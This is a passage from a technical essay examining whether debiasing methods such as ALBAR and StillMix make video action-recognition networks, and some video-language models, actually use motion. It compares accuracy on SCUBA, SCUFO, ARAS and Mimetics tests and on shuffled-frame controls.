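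Subtracting still-clip maps would fail badly here. The still clips provide no evidence for any class, so nearly all of the original score would count as motion. The subtraction handled the plain frame-averaging model correctly, so the failure comes from training on still clips.

The ALBAR network trained with only the first two terms comes close to this in practice. Its contrasted accuracy was 14.5 points higher than with ordinary training, but only because it failed on still clips. It recognised fewer moving actors on new backgrounds and did worse with conflicting actors.

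The full version of ALBAR evidently changed how the network processes moving clips. Accuracy on HMDB51 rose by 9.6 points on SCUBA and 11.5 with conflicting actors, and a stillness detector wouldn't change the answers on moving clips. But contrasted accuracy exaggerates ALBAR's advantage over StillMix. ALBAR leads by 12.9 points on that measure, and only 1.7 of those points come from recognising more moving actors.

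On Kinetics, Fioresi and colleagues measured a contrasted accuracy of 44.7 per cent for ALBAR and 36.6 per cent for StillMix. ALBAR's SCUBA accuracy was about a point lower than StillMix's, so all of its lead came from still clips. Compared with ordinary training, ALBAR cut SCUFO accuracy from 20.3 to 0.1 per cent but raised SCUBA accuracy by only 1.8 points. This is about what one would expect if the network had mostly learned to treat still clips differently.

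Ordinary accuracy also suggests that a network trained with ALBAR still uses appearance. ALBAR lowered accuracy on UCF-101 only from 95.5 to 95.0 per cent, and a network that had stopped using appearance would probably lose more than that. The best network that Ilic and colleagues trained on moving noise, where single frames show nothing, reached 74 per cent on the same dataset. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because noise also removes detail that helps a network follow movement.

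*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes a similar problem in answering questions about images. Researchers had built a test set that broke the usual link between a question's wording and its answer. But almost all the methods evaluated on this set were designed specifically to do well on it, which defeated its purpose. SCUFO is in a similar position when the training clips, like the test clips, repeat a single frame.

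### Tests that differ from the training

SCUBA and the conflicting-actors test are better evidence because something moves in every clip, so detecting completely still clips doesn't help a network do well on them. But a network could also do well by learning to ignore whatever part of the picture stays still, then recognising the remaining actor from pose and equipment. It would be using motion only to find the actor, not to identify the action. StillMix trains networks to do something close to this, since they should ignore the motionless layer in its blended clips.

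Real footage avoids that overlap. ALBAR raised accuracy from 57.6 to 59.8 per cent on ARAS, a set of 1,038 videos of Kinetics actions in unusual places. The gain is encouraging, but it amounts to about 23 more videos classified correctly, and ARAS tests reliance on scenery rather than on appearance in general.

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) shows that results on a test resembling the training clips can differ from results on an independent test. The researchers pasted actors from 50 Kinetics classes onto unrelated photographs and added these clips to the training data. They then tested on actors with swapped backgrounds and on Mimetics, a set of videos in which people mime actions without the usual setting. Their networks included the SlowOnly network described earlier and one with a second branch that receives only the cut-out actor.

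| Network | Ordinary clips, before and after | Swapped backgrounds, before and after | Mimetics, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | 49.9 → 46.6 | 9.6 → 14.7 | 6.9 → 10.2 |
| With a cut-out branch | 52.2 → 39.7 | 12.8 → 24.3 | 7.9 → 9.1 |

The second network gained more than twice as much accuracy as the first on swapped backgrounds, but less than half as much on Mimetics. Some of its gain on swapped backgrounds may therefore be specific to pasted actors. Both networks also lost accuracy on ordinary clips, where the background is often a useful clue.

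Panning slowly across a single photograph would be a more direct check for a network trained on still clips. The resulting clip contains motion, but the motion is unrelated to the action. If the network recognises dog walking from a panned photograph after failing on the still version, it has learned to detect stillness and continues to use appearance. The pan can't be too small, because ALBAR's last term makes the network insensitive to small changes around a still clip. Fioresi and colleagues don't report this test or one with shuffled frames.

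The same issue arises in video language models. Siam fine-tuned both Molmo and Sa2VA on split-screen videos with a still copy in one half. Sa2VA's score on split-screen videos rose from 28.5 to 31.1. It rose almost as much, from 29.1 to 31.2, when the two halves were stacked vertically. That layout was missing from the training data, so the model hadn't just memorised the arrangement. On a different dataset, the gain was only 0.7 points.

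*Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses shuffled frames instead. The training reward is the model's score on the ordered video minus its score on a shuffled copy. This difference also grows if the model gets worse on shuffled frames, although the updates come only from its answers to ordered ones. A larger gap between ordered and shuffled accuracy after this training would therefore need support from other tests.

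Reward training can change scores on control inputs even when it includes no shuffled frames. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) rewarded models for correct answers about simulated collisions. One model's accuracy rose from 37.1 to 41.9 per cent with ordered frames, but from 17.1 to 27.6 per cent with no frames. Some of the gain without frames may only reflect better-formatted answers, since guessing would give 25 per cent. Across all their evaluations, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of ordered over shuffled frames included zero. Many intervals are wide, so small advantages remain possible, but the higher accuracy is not good evidence that the models learned to use order.

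### The retrained network is a different network

As with remove-and-retrain, an explanation of the retrained network doesn't explain the original, even if the two are about equally accurate on ordinary clips. On HMDB51, the ordinary network classified 73.9 per cent of the test clips correctly and the ALBAR network 72.8 per cent, but their accuracy differed by almost ten points when the actors appeared in front of new backgrounds.
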